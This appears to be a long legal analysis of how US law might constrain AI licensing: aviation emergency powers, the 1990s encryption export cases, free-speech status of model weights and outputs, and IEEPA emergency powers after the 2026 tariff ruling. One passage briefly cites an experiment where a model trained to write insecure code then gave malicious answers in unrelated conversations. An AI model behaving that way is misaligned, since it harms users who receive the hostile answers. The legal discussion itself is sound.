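FAA officials have less opportunity for political reprisal than FCC officials, who regulate broadcasters that air jokes about the President. Frontier models answer questions about politicians, so officials at an AI agency would be more tempted to retaliate than FAA officials are.

Aviation standards also make it easier to tell a safety decision from a pretext. Airliner designers, for instance, have to show that a catastrophic failure of a system is extremely improbable, which usually means less than one in a billion flight hours. AI researchers can test how often a model helps with dangerous requests or breaks rules, but they have not agreed on what score makes a model safe enough to release, or on how well such tests predict its behaviour elsewhere. An official could therefore choose a test that a disfavoured company's model was likely to fail.

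AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. A developer could ask a court to review an order, but a specialised board could examine the technical evidence faster. Congress could create such a board, although the President's power to dismiss its members would make it less independent than the NTSB was in Hoover's day.

Frequent use has also been a safeguard. The FAA closed about 470 emergency cases a year in the 1990s, most of them against people unknown to politicians. Auditors could compare its regional offices and ask why emergency orders began 38 percent of certificate actions in the Southwest but only 14 percent in the South. An AI agency would oversee a handful of companies whose chief executives know the President personally. If it issued one emergency order a year, there would be too few to establish a normal rate and tell whether it had treated a company unusually harshly. This safeguard is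 weak even in aviation for groundings, which are rare. Before the MAX, the FAA had last grounded a new aircraft type in 2013.

Aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures and defects to the FAA, and investigators can recover wreckage and flight recorders after a crash. State laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents are the beginnings of a similar system. A developer can also keep detailed logs of a model that runs on its own servers, though not of a downloaded copy. But the FAA had two crashes to compare when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, while an official using the emergency powers that some bills propose for AI might have to act before the first disaster, with only disputed test results as evidence.

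## Export licences for encryption software and the status of AI models as speech

In the 1990s, Americans needed a federal licence to publish encryption code on the internet, because officials classed it as a munition. A few academics and programmers sued, and their cases are still the main precedents on whether requiring a licence to release software amounts to requiring a licence to speak. The government relaxed its rules before the Supreme Court could hear any of the cases.

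### Snuffle

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications, and officials argued that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could hide their messages if strong encryption spread. The Arms Export Control Act let the President list "defense articles" that nobody could export without a licence. The State Department, which kept the list, put encryption software on it along with tanks and radar.

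Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the list covered encryption programs but not hash functions, which turn a message into a fingerprint of fixed length. He thought the distinction absurd, so he wrote Snuffle, a program that showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added a hash function.

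In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his work. Officials told him he needed a licence for both the program and his academic paper about it. They dropped the claim about the paper in 1995, after he sued.

Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal trial judge in California, first ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton had just moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, writing in his order that the government controlled the software for its "functional capacity", not for any information in it. Patel struck down the new rules too, in a 1997 decision in the same case.

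### A book and a diskette

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. Officials said anyone could export the book, but when Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code, they told him it was a munition.

Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). He assumed that the code was speech but found the rule content-neutral, because officials objected to what foreigners could do with the diskette, not to any idea on it. He therefore applied the intermediate test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. Under that test, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more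 than that interest requires.

Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to consider this, writing that the court "will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision". The statute also barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list, which left Karn with only his constitutional claims. He appealed, but responsibility for the rules moved to the Commerce Department before the appeals court ruled, and the court sent the case back.

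If judges reviewed AI licences this way, intermediate scrutiny would hardly constrain officials. If a dangerous thing is already available, that is surely relevant to whether banning it does any good. Richey did have a reason for treating the two formats differently, since Karn conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort.

### What a licence for speech must contain

The Supreme Court has set rules for licences of this kind in cases about older technology. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censorship board. The state admitted that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court threw out his conviction because the board could have kept a film off the screen for months while its owner fought in court. The Court held that a censor may hold up speech only for a short, fixed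 time, and that the courts must be able to rule promptly. The censor must also bring the case and prove that the speech is unprotected.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down, 4–3, a Cleveland suburb's ordinance requiring newspapers to get an annual permit from the mayor before putting newsracks on public property. The mayor could refuse by stating that a permit was not in the public interest. Even if a city may ban newsracks altogether, it may not let an official choose which newspapers get them. A publisher can also sue without first applying for a permit, because a newspaper that needs the mayor's approval may soften its coverage of him even if he never abuses the power.

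The Court had accepted the same "public interest" standard for broadcasters because frequencies are scarce, but that reason does not apply to an AI licence. If releasing a model is speech, *Lakewood* would therefore be the more relevant precedent.

On the government's appeal, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied these requirements to the encryption licence in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) and ruled for Bernstein, two to one. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard Judge Betty Fletcher called "little better than no constraint at all". Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the result. Because the licensing rules had already failed on time limits and court review, Fletcher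 did not decide whether the government also had to be the one to start the lawsuit, a duty that some Supreme Court justices would not apply to every licence.

The government replied that its rules were like a building code. In *Lakewood*, the Court had said that publishers cannot challenge a building-permit law in advance just because a mayor might someday use it to stop a newspaper's printing plant, since such a law seldom gives officials a chance to censor anyone. Fletcher answered that the encryption rules applied directly to scientific writing and regularly put it before a censor. She cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software companies said they had good reason not to criticise the officials who controlled their exports.

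A permit to build a data centre would probably count as a building permit. A licence for each new model would look more like Lakewood's newsrack permits, because a few companies would have to keep applying to the same officials.

The Supreme Court has since relaxed part of this law. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large gatherings in parks, it held that content-neutral permits do not need *Freedman*'s procedures. Under *Thomas*, the standards for granting a permit must still be definite enough to guide the official and to let a court review the decision. Mark and Scher therefore go too far when they infer that a content-neutral AI licence would need no procedural safeguards.

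### How the encryption cases ended

Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months before the Ninth Circuit, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion and ordered a larger group of its judges to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2000 to let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence, as long as they notified the government. The case went back to Judge Patel, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, it ended in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

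*Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein 2003) reported that a government lawyer had assured Judge Patel that officials did not want researchers to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these assurances and left the constitutional question open. The government had also avoided an appeals court ruling in *Progressive* by dropping the case. An AI agency that feared a bad precedent could likewise grant one developer's demands and keep the rule for everyone else.

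Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, won a ruling that survived. He wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but might need a licence to send it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. What the code does affects how far the government may regulate it, but does not remove the protection. The judges said the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural", which is much more than Richey had required. They did not decide whether the encryption rules met this test, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules.

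The Third Circuit took a narrower view of code in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). New Jersey had made it a crime to give people in the state files for 3D-printing guns unless they were licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that the files were speech. The judges agreed that some code is speech, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because its complaint lumped together printer-ready files, design files and plain text without showing what anyone used them to express. It had declined the trial judge's invitation to add details.

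Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, while *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal post, calls it a new obstacle. Both readings are reasonable, because companies now have an appellate ruling that the First Amendment covers some code, but they must bring evidence about their own. Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide whether code that communicates something is covered without that evidence.

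### Source code and model weights

A developer's training code is the easiest part of an AI system to protect as speech, because engineers write it in languages such as Python, discuss it and teach it in graduate courses. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as speech, though perhaps with less protection for a company than for a university researcher. Requiring a federal licence to publish a training algorithm would closely resemble the licensing requirement Bernstein fought. Requiring one to run the algorithm on 50,000 chips would be different, because engineers can explain an algorithm to colleagues without running it at that scale.

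Weights are harder to classify. Mark and Scher argue that weights are instructions to a machine and that no one exchanges ideas through the individual numbers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein reached a similar conclusion in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). The difference in scale between source code and weights supports their view. Snuffle fitted on four pages, but a trillion weights, printed a thousand to a page, would fill a billion pages, too many for anyone to read.

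Mark and Scher also compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code. This misreads the ruling, in which the court said in a footnote that it expressed no opinion on object code because Snuffle did not include any.

A developer could answer that researchers do study published weights, alter them and report what changes, so the weights have an expressive use even if few people download them for that purpose. The dissenting judge in *Bernstein* would have rejected this argument, because he thought that most people who obtained encryption code wanted to encrypt things, and that a minority who used it to communicate could not make its export speech.

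The developer's better argument is that a ban on publishing weights would burden speech even if the weights themselves are not speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used to print newspapers. Ink is not speech, but taxing it burdens those who print with it. People use models to write essays, satire and legal arguments, and a ban on publishing weights would take that tool from anyone who wanted to run it on their own computer. The government could reply that these people can still write with other models, or with the same one online.

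### What a model writes

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects much of what models write, largely because people have a right to read it and to use it in their own speech. Courts have protected readers even when the author had no rights to assert. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing for communist propaganda mailed from abroad.

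Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that nobody with free speech rights is speaking when a model answers a question, because the developer does not know what the model will write and the model has no rights. Mark and Scher avoid much of this problem by treating the output as the user's speech. A candidate who drafts a leaflet with a model's help, for example, is clearly speaking. Their argument is weaker when the model does more by itself, and it fits poorly when a child asks a chatbot a question.

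A Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, tested these theories in 2025. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one and died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Judge Anne Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's words are speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

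*Garcia* is only a rough guide to licensing. Garcia sought damages for harm that had already happened to one person. Refusing a licence would stop millions of people from using a model lawfully because a few might misuse it, and a judge would find it much harder to set aside those users' interest in reading and writing with it.

Computers can carry out some AI outputs without anyone needing to read them, such as an agent's commands to move money between accounts. Mark and Scher cite *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), about software that generated signals for when to trade. The seller had told customers to follow the signals automatically, and the Second Circuit held that instructions sold for that purpose did not have the protection of ordinary speech. A licence requirement aimed at the actions of AI agents would therefore be easier to defend than one aimed at chatbot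 text.

### A developer's choices in training

Developers also decide how a model should behave, including which requests it refuses and how it discusses abortion or an election. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the best precedent for protecting these choices. Texas and Florida had limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for more analysis, but a majority said that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content rules.

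A developer that writes down how its model should treat political questions, then trains the model to comply, has made a similar choice. But the comparison is imperfect, because a platform's staff can read a post and decide to remove it, while a developer shapes answers it will never see and doesn't fully control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in *Moody* whether a company would still be expressing itself if it let an AI model decide which posts were hateful.

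If a court accepted the comparison, the government could not make political balance a condition of an AI licence or refuse a licence because it disliked a developer's public statements. A requirement that models refuse to explain how to make nerve gas would be more likely to survive, but Mark and Scher are not consistent about why. They liken such a requirement to a ban on conduct, and contrast it with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's avoidance of the Tiananmen Square protests, which they regard as censorship. Yet they accept elsewhere that instructions for making a bioweapon are speech. The more convincing distinction is that a reader can use the instructions to kill people, while the harm officials see in criticism of a government depends on its persuading somebody.

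Safety requirements can also change what a model writes on unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to programming. A developer might argue from this that a mandatory safety test would distort its model's political answers. The developer would need evidence from its own model, and a court might still call the effect incidental.

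### How the level of scrutiny changes the result

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It found the law content-neutral, because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on the app's 170 million American users, and applied intermediate scrutiny. The justices gave considerable weight to Congress's predictions about national security.

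The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app. The Court did not rely on this argument, which is closer to an objection to content.

A judge could deal with an AI licence in the same way, without deciding whether weights are speech. The Second Circuit had already done something similar in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher list several later cases that the government won on similar grounds, including the prosecution of an engineer for exporting software that simulated a nuclear plant.

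The result would depend partly on which danger the licence addressed. A rule against releasing models that break into computer networks looks content-neutral. A rule against models that explain how to grow a pathogen depends on what the model tells its user, and Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would apply strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the rule covered neither much more nor much less speech than necessary. If a foreign company had already published an equally capable model, the licence could fail strict scrutiny because it would leave the danger largely in place. The foreign model should also matter under intermediate scrutiny, which the Sixth Circuit said requires a rule to reduce the harm in a "direct and material way". Richey would have left the question to the President.

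*TikTok v. Garland* is weaker support for an AI agency's licensing decisions than it would be for an act of Congress. Congress had named TikTok in the statute and explained why, so the Court was not reviewing an official's decision to approve one company's app and reject another's.

### A permit to publish weights

Suppose Congress enacted this:

> No person may publish the weights of a frontier model without a permit from the Under Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary may refuse a permit if publication would pose an unacceptable risk to the public.

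A company applies in January to publish a model it already sells online. In September the Under Secretary refuses, writing only that the risk is unacceptable.

The company first has to persuade a court that the First Amendment covers publishing weights. After the Third Circuit's ruling, it should submit statements from scientists who intend to study the weights, not just assert that code is speech. If the court isn't persuaded, it will probably uphold the permit system. The company could still argue that the refusal was arbitrary, and it might win because the Under Secretary gave only a one-sentence explanation, but the Under Secretary could then refuse again with better reasons.

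If the First Amendment covers the weights, "unacceptable risk" is very likely too vague. The statute does not specify what kind of harm counts, how likely it must be, or whether to compare the model with ones already available. An Under Secretary could approve an ally's model and refuse a critic's with identical test results, and a judge would have no standard for finding either decision wrong. Under *Thomas*, even a content-neutral permit needs definite standards. The eight-month wait would also be a defect if the court considered the permit content-based.

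The government has a good reply: under *Lakewood*, an agency can cure a vague standard by adopting binding limits on its own discretion. If the Under Secretary had issued rules defining "unacceptable" by particular tests and scores before the first application, a court might uphold the statute as narrowed by those rules. But a promise to be reasonable would not be enough, because under *Lakewood* courts may not presume that officials will act in good faith.

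A safer statute would require the Under Secretary to decide within 45 days, and would allow refusal only if government testers found that the model gave an untrained person substantially more help in making a biological weapon than already available models do. Naming the danger makes the rule look more content-based, which makes strict scrutiny more likely. The precise rule is still the better choice, because it can survive strict scrutiny if the evidence is good, while a permit that leaves the decision entirely to the official's discretion fails whether or not strict scrutiny applies.

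Congress would also have to decide what happens if the Under Secretary misses the deadline. In an ordinary licensing system the company keeps waiting, but *Freedman* forbids this for content-based licences. If a missed deadline instead counts as approval, the licensing power becomes something close to a power to block releases, and an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by accident. *Freedman* does allow a short hold while a court decides. The hold matters more for model weights than it did for films, because Maryland could still have stopped later screenings, but nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.

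## Emergency economic powers and the 2026 tariff ruling

In 1917 Congress let the President control trade with the country's wartime enemies. Later presidents used that power and its successor to close American banks and, in 2025, to tax goods from almost every country. The Supreme Court ended the tariffs in February 2026 but left most of the power in place, including the authority to require licences.

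### From enemy trade to household gold

The Trading with the Enemy Act was one of 22 statutes that let President Wilson take control of private property for the First World War, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024). Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act let the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit", "by means of licenses or otherwise", currency dealings, gold exports, and transfers of credit or property between the United States and any foreign country, friendly or not. Congress excluded credit transactions wholly within the United States.

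That limit lasted until 1933. Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March, in the middle of a bank run, and two days later he closed every bank in the country. He cited section 5(b), although the war had ended 14 years earlier and most of the money was domestic. Congress approved the closure by law on 9 March, after a House debate of about 40 minutes. The same law extended section 5(b) to domestic banking, and to any national emergency the President declared in peacetime.

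In April Roosevelt used the new wording to make Americans sell their gold to the Federal Reserve by 1 May, at $20.67 an ounce. They could keep jewellery, rare coins and $100 worth of ordinary gold coin. Anyone who hoarded more risked ten years in prison. A New York judge later found a version of the order invalid because Congress had given the Secretary of the Treasury, not the President, the power to demand gold. The Treasury then issued its own order.

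In July 1941 Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. The freeze also covered Japanese immigrants who had lived in the country for decades, because American law did not let them become citizens. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Treasury agents closed Japanese-run shops and banks, and many families lost access to their savings. The Treasury soon eased the rules for long-term residents, but the government kept the Japanese banks' assets. Thousands of depositors, many of them American citizens, were still trying to recover their money in 1967, when the Supreme Court let their claims go ahead.

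Congress widened section 5(b) again in December 1941, adding, among other things, a power to "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreigner had an interest. Thirty years later President Nixon put a temporary 10 percent surcharge on most imports. He cited other statutes, but when an importer sued, the government's lawyers defended the surcharge under the 1941 wording, and an appeals court agreed.

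### The reforms of the 1970s and the lost veto

In the 1970s, congressional committees found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Nobody had ended Roosevelt's emergency of 1933, and later presidents had added more. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 required the President to renew each emergency every year. It also let Congress end one by a majority vote of both houses, without the President's signature.

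A year later Congress limited the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for other emergencies. To use IEEPA, the President must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He may then regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Congress deliberately left out the power over purely domestic transactions that Roosevelt had used.

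Six years later, the Supreme Court removed the most important check, Congress's power to end emergencies on its own. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, to stay in the country, but the House of Representatives overruled the judge under a statute that let either house do so by resolution. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held 7–2 that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the President. Congress's power to end emergencies had the same defect because it also bypassed the President.

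In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency. The President can veto that resolution, so ending an emergency against the President's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even bringing a resolution to a vote can be hard. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51–48 to end the emergency behind President Trump's tariffs on Canada, but House leaders had already avoided a vote by passing a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count toward the Act's deadline for holding one.

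Casey and colleagues report that emergencies under IEEPA often last nearly a decade, and that Congress did not try to end one until 2023. The first, which President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, is still in force. Congress has repeatedly told presidents to use IEEPA for sanctions it wanted, so a long emergency does not always mean that Congress has lost control. Some scholars think the Act mostly helps presidents carry out Congress's wishes quickly.

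Carter's order is also a good argument for broad emergency powers. Ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, Iran announced that it would withdraw its money from American banks. Carter froze about $12 billion the same day, and the United States used the money to bargain for the hostages' release. If he had needed a new statute, Iran would have withdrawn the money before Congress could vote.

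An AI law could keep this speed without making the power permanent. Congress could let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after, say, 60 days unless both houses approved it. The President would then need a majority in each house to continue the order, whereas opponents now need two-thirds to stop one. *Chadha* allows this because the approval would be a new law.

### American charities after 2001

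After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush used IEEPA to freeze the assets of people and groups he linked to terrorism. Congress soon amended the Act to let the Treasury freeze property while still investigating the owner, and to let the government show judges secret evidence that the owner could not see. That December the Treasury froze the funds of three Muslim charities, one in Texas and two in Illinois.

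One of the Illinois charities, Global Relief, argued that IEEPA did not apply to it because the law covers only foreign property and Global Relief was an American corporation. The federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed in 2002, reasoning that the charity held its money for the benefit of people abroad, who therefore had an "interest" in it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the freeze on the Texas charity, the Holy Land Foundation, in 2003, and a jury later convicted its leaders of funding Hamas.

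Other courts demanded more from the government. In February 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, pending an investigation. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment and therefore required probable cause. The judge also ruled that the Treasury had violated due process by failing to explain its suspicions. The Ninth Circuit reached similar conclusions about an Oregon charity, Al Haramain, but upheld the Treasury's final decision against the charity because better notice would not have changed the result.

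These rulings help any company that faces an emergency order by establishing that it is entitled to the government's reasons. But they came late, and KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, could not operate during the more than three years it waited for its ruling. An AI developer has far more money for lawyers than KindHearts did, but if its assets were frozen, it would need the Treasury's permission to pay them.

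### Two words in the tariff case

In 2025 President Trump became the first President to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs. In February he declared emergencies over illegal drugs and put tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. In April he declared another emergency, over the trade deficit, and imposed a tariff of at least 10 percent on almost all trading partners. Further increases that month brought the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145 percent.

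Several small businesses and 12 states sued. The Supreme Court said the government's case rested on "two words separated by 16 others": "regulate" and "importation". The government read them to authorize tariffs on any product from any country, at any rate and for any length of time.

On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled against the President, 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority that included Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. They held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. The government could not name any other statute in which "regulate" includes taxation. It conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of shares but may not tax it. IEEPA also applies "regulate" to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

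The government argued that IEEPA lets the President ban imports altogether, so it must also allow tariffs, which are milder. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, pointed out that under the majority's reading the President could block every product from China but could not charge a $1 tariff on any of them. The majority answered that a tariff is a different kind of measure because it raises revenue, and the Constitution gives that power to Congress.

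There is a practical reason to treat tariffs differently from import bans, though Kavanaugh's example makes the distinction sound odd. Unlike an import ban, a tariff raises money, which gives the President a reason to keep the emergency going.

Kavanaugh's stronger argument was that when Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, it copied wording that an appeals court had recently read to allow Nixon's surcharge. The majority thought one ruling from a specialised lower court, which had stressed the surcharge's limits, was not enough to settle what the words meant.

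The government had collected about $166 billion from more than 330,000 importers, according to The National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but let the government keep collecting them during the appeals. By late October 2026, customs officials had validated, but not necessarily paid, nearly $138 billion in refunds.

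The government is resisting a general refund order, arguing that importers with older claims must each get a court order. In October a trade court judge let importers who had not filed their own suits proceed as a class. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* that the class's lawyers have since asked for automatic refunds to all eligible importers.

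An AI company would be worse off than the importers. If an unlawful order kept its model off the market for a year, competitors would release better models in the meantime, and a refund could not undo that.

The President also immediately replaced some of the tariffs under the law Roberts had cited, which allows surcharges of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that government lawyers had earlier told a court that this law had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. The new tariffs were at least limited in size and duration, unlike those under IEEPA.

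### Why only three justices used the major questions doctrine

The Court first adopted the name "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), though it had applied the idea before. Under President Obama, the Environmental Protection Agency had used its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to issue a plan that would move electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Court ruled 6–3 that these words were not clear enough to authorize such a large change to the industry.

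In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court applied the same reasoning to an emergency power. A statute let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules on student loans during a national emergency, and the Biden administration tried to use it to cancel about $430 billion of debt because of COVID-19. The Court again ruled 6–3 against the government. In both cases the statute's words could arguably have covered what the agency did, but the majority required more explicit authorization for so large a power.

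In the tariff case, Roberts applied the major questions doctrine in a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He wrote that the stakes were far greater than in the earlier cases. The government itself had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. It also argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts replied that the government had lost the same argument in *Nebraska*, and that presidents with emergency powers tend to find emergencies.

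Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation gave the same answer. She had dissented in both earlier cases because she believed the Court was overriding choices Congress had made. IEEPA combines nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible powers. Apart from the one in dispute, none of them raises revenue. Jackson added that the committee reports from 1941 and 1977 describe a power to freeze and control foreign property and do not mention taxes.

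Gorsuch accused the three of inconsistency because they had read equally broad words generously when other officials relied on them. He also gave the best argument for a strict rule. If a court wrongly reads an unclear statute as giving the President a power, Congress can hardly take that power back, because the President will veto the repeal. *Chadha* created this problem for emergencies, and Gorsuch's argument extends it to statutes in general.

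Barrett wants a milder version of the doctrine. She sees it as part of reading a statute in context, because a sensible reader would expect Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. She would accept less obvious signs of Congress's intention than Gorsuch would, and she worries that a stricter rule would let judges reject the most natural reading of a law.

### Loper Bright

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, even if they would have chosen a different one. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still learn from an agency's experience.

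*Loper Bright* removes the benefit an agency used to get from unclear statutory wording, while the major questions doctrine makes unclear wording a reason for the agency to lose if the power it claims is large enough. In Gorsuch's view, *Chevron* and the major questions doctrine had pulled in opposite directions, and the end of *Chevron* resolved the conflict.

Congress can still leave decisions to an agency. Under *Loper Bright*, it may direct an agency to define a term or to do what is "appropriate", and a judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. If an AI law directed the Secretary of Commerce to define "frontier model" by rule, the definition would therefore be largely up to the Secretary. If Congress used the term without defining it or delegating the definition, judges would define it.

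### An AI licence by emergency order

A President who wanted to license AI models under IEEPA could point to the Act's text, which allows the President to regulate transactions "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". The government had no such explicit wording to support its tariffs. The Treasury routinely licenses dealings with sanctioned countries that would otherwise be forbidden. The Commerce Department's 1996 encryption rules also rested on IEEPA, because the ordinary export statute had lapsed. The ruling that "regulate" does not mean "tax" would do little to help a developer challenge a licensing requirement, unless the government charged a large fee for the licence.

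The developer's stronger argument is that the licence lacks the foreign element IEEPA requires. IEEPA fits a ban on using a Chinese company's model in the United States, since the model is foreign property, and a licence for selling access to customers abroad. Requiring a licence for an American company to sell to Americans is much harder to justify. The government could cite possible theft by foreign spies as the foreign threat, but it would also have to show that a foreigner has an interest in the property.

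The charity cases partly support the government, because courts found foreign interests in the assets of American organisations. But Global Relief existed to spend its money on people overseas, whereas a developer's foreign customers pay for a service and have no similar claim to the model. If a few foreign shareholders were enough to create such an interest, IEEPA would cover nearly every large American company, which would restore the domestic power that Congress left out in 1977.

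The Act also has an exemption that could defeat many AI orders. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate, even indirectly, trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. In 1994 it extended the exemption to information in any format. The exemption does not cover exports that the government already controls for certain security reasons.

TikTok relied on this exemption in 2020, when President Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban the app. The government said it was regulating TikTok's business dealings, not its users' videos. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the ban, because shutting down the service would indirectly stop Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad. President Biden withdrew the order the following year, before Congress passed the statute at issue in *TikTok v. Garland*.

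A company that offers a chatbot across borders could make the same argument, since most of what it sends is text. The government has two decent replies. Treasury rules have long excluded from the exemption any material that doesn't exist when the parties make their deal, and a chatbot writes its answers afterwards. The rules also treat some exported software differently from information. That distinction would matter most for model weights, which a court might see as closer to software than to a film. No court has decided either question for AI.

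The major questions doctrine would probably matter most if the government required licences for domestic releases. In almost 50 years, presidents have used IEEPA mainly for sanctions and controls on foreign trade, and none has used it to license an entire domestic industry. Under the test Gorsuch used in the tariff case, that history counts heavily against the government. Its past controls on encryption exports would make a licence requirement for foreign sales look much less novel.

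The government would invoke Kavanaugh's argument from *Consumers' Research* about national security and foreign policy. In the tariff case, two other justices joined him in arguing that foreign-affairs statutes should be exempt from the doctrine. Roberts rejected the exemption for tariffs, partly because the President has no power of his own to impose them in peacetime, but he left open the possibility of an exemption where the President does have such a power. Gorsuch took a similar view and cited law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who doubt that IEEPA is connected closely enough to the President's own powers to deserve special treatment.

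Even the three dissenters might not all vote to uphold a domestic licence. Thomas wrote separately that Congress may give the President its power to regulate foreign trade, but not its power to make rules for trade among the states. On that view, a President could not license sales between California and Texas under IEEPA even if the Act clearly allowed it.

### How strong the doctrine is now

In 2023, Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* described the doctrine as a threat to any federal AI rule. It warned that nobody could know whether a new technology regulator's decisions would survive in court, because the justices had been vague about what counts as a major question. It also raised the possibility that they were using the doctrine only against Democratic policies.

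Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, thinks the major questions doctrine now looks weaker. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, he points out that Roberts and Kagan gave essentially the same reasons for reading IEEPA narrowly, and that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided differently without the doctrine. Levin calls Barrett's remaining support "nominal at best".

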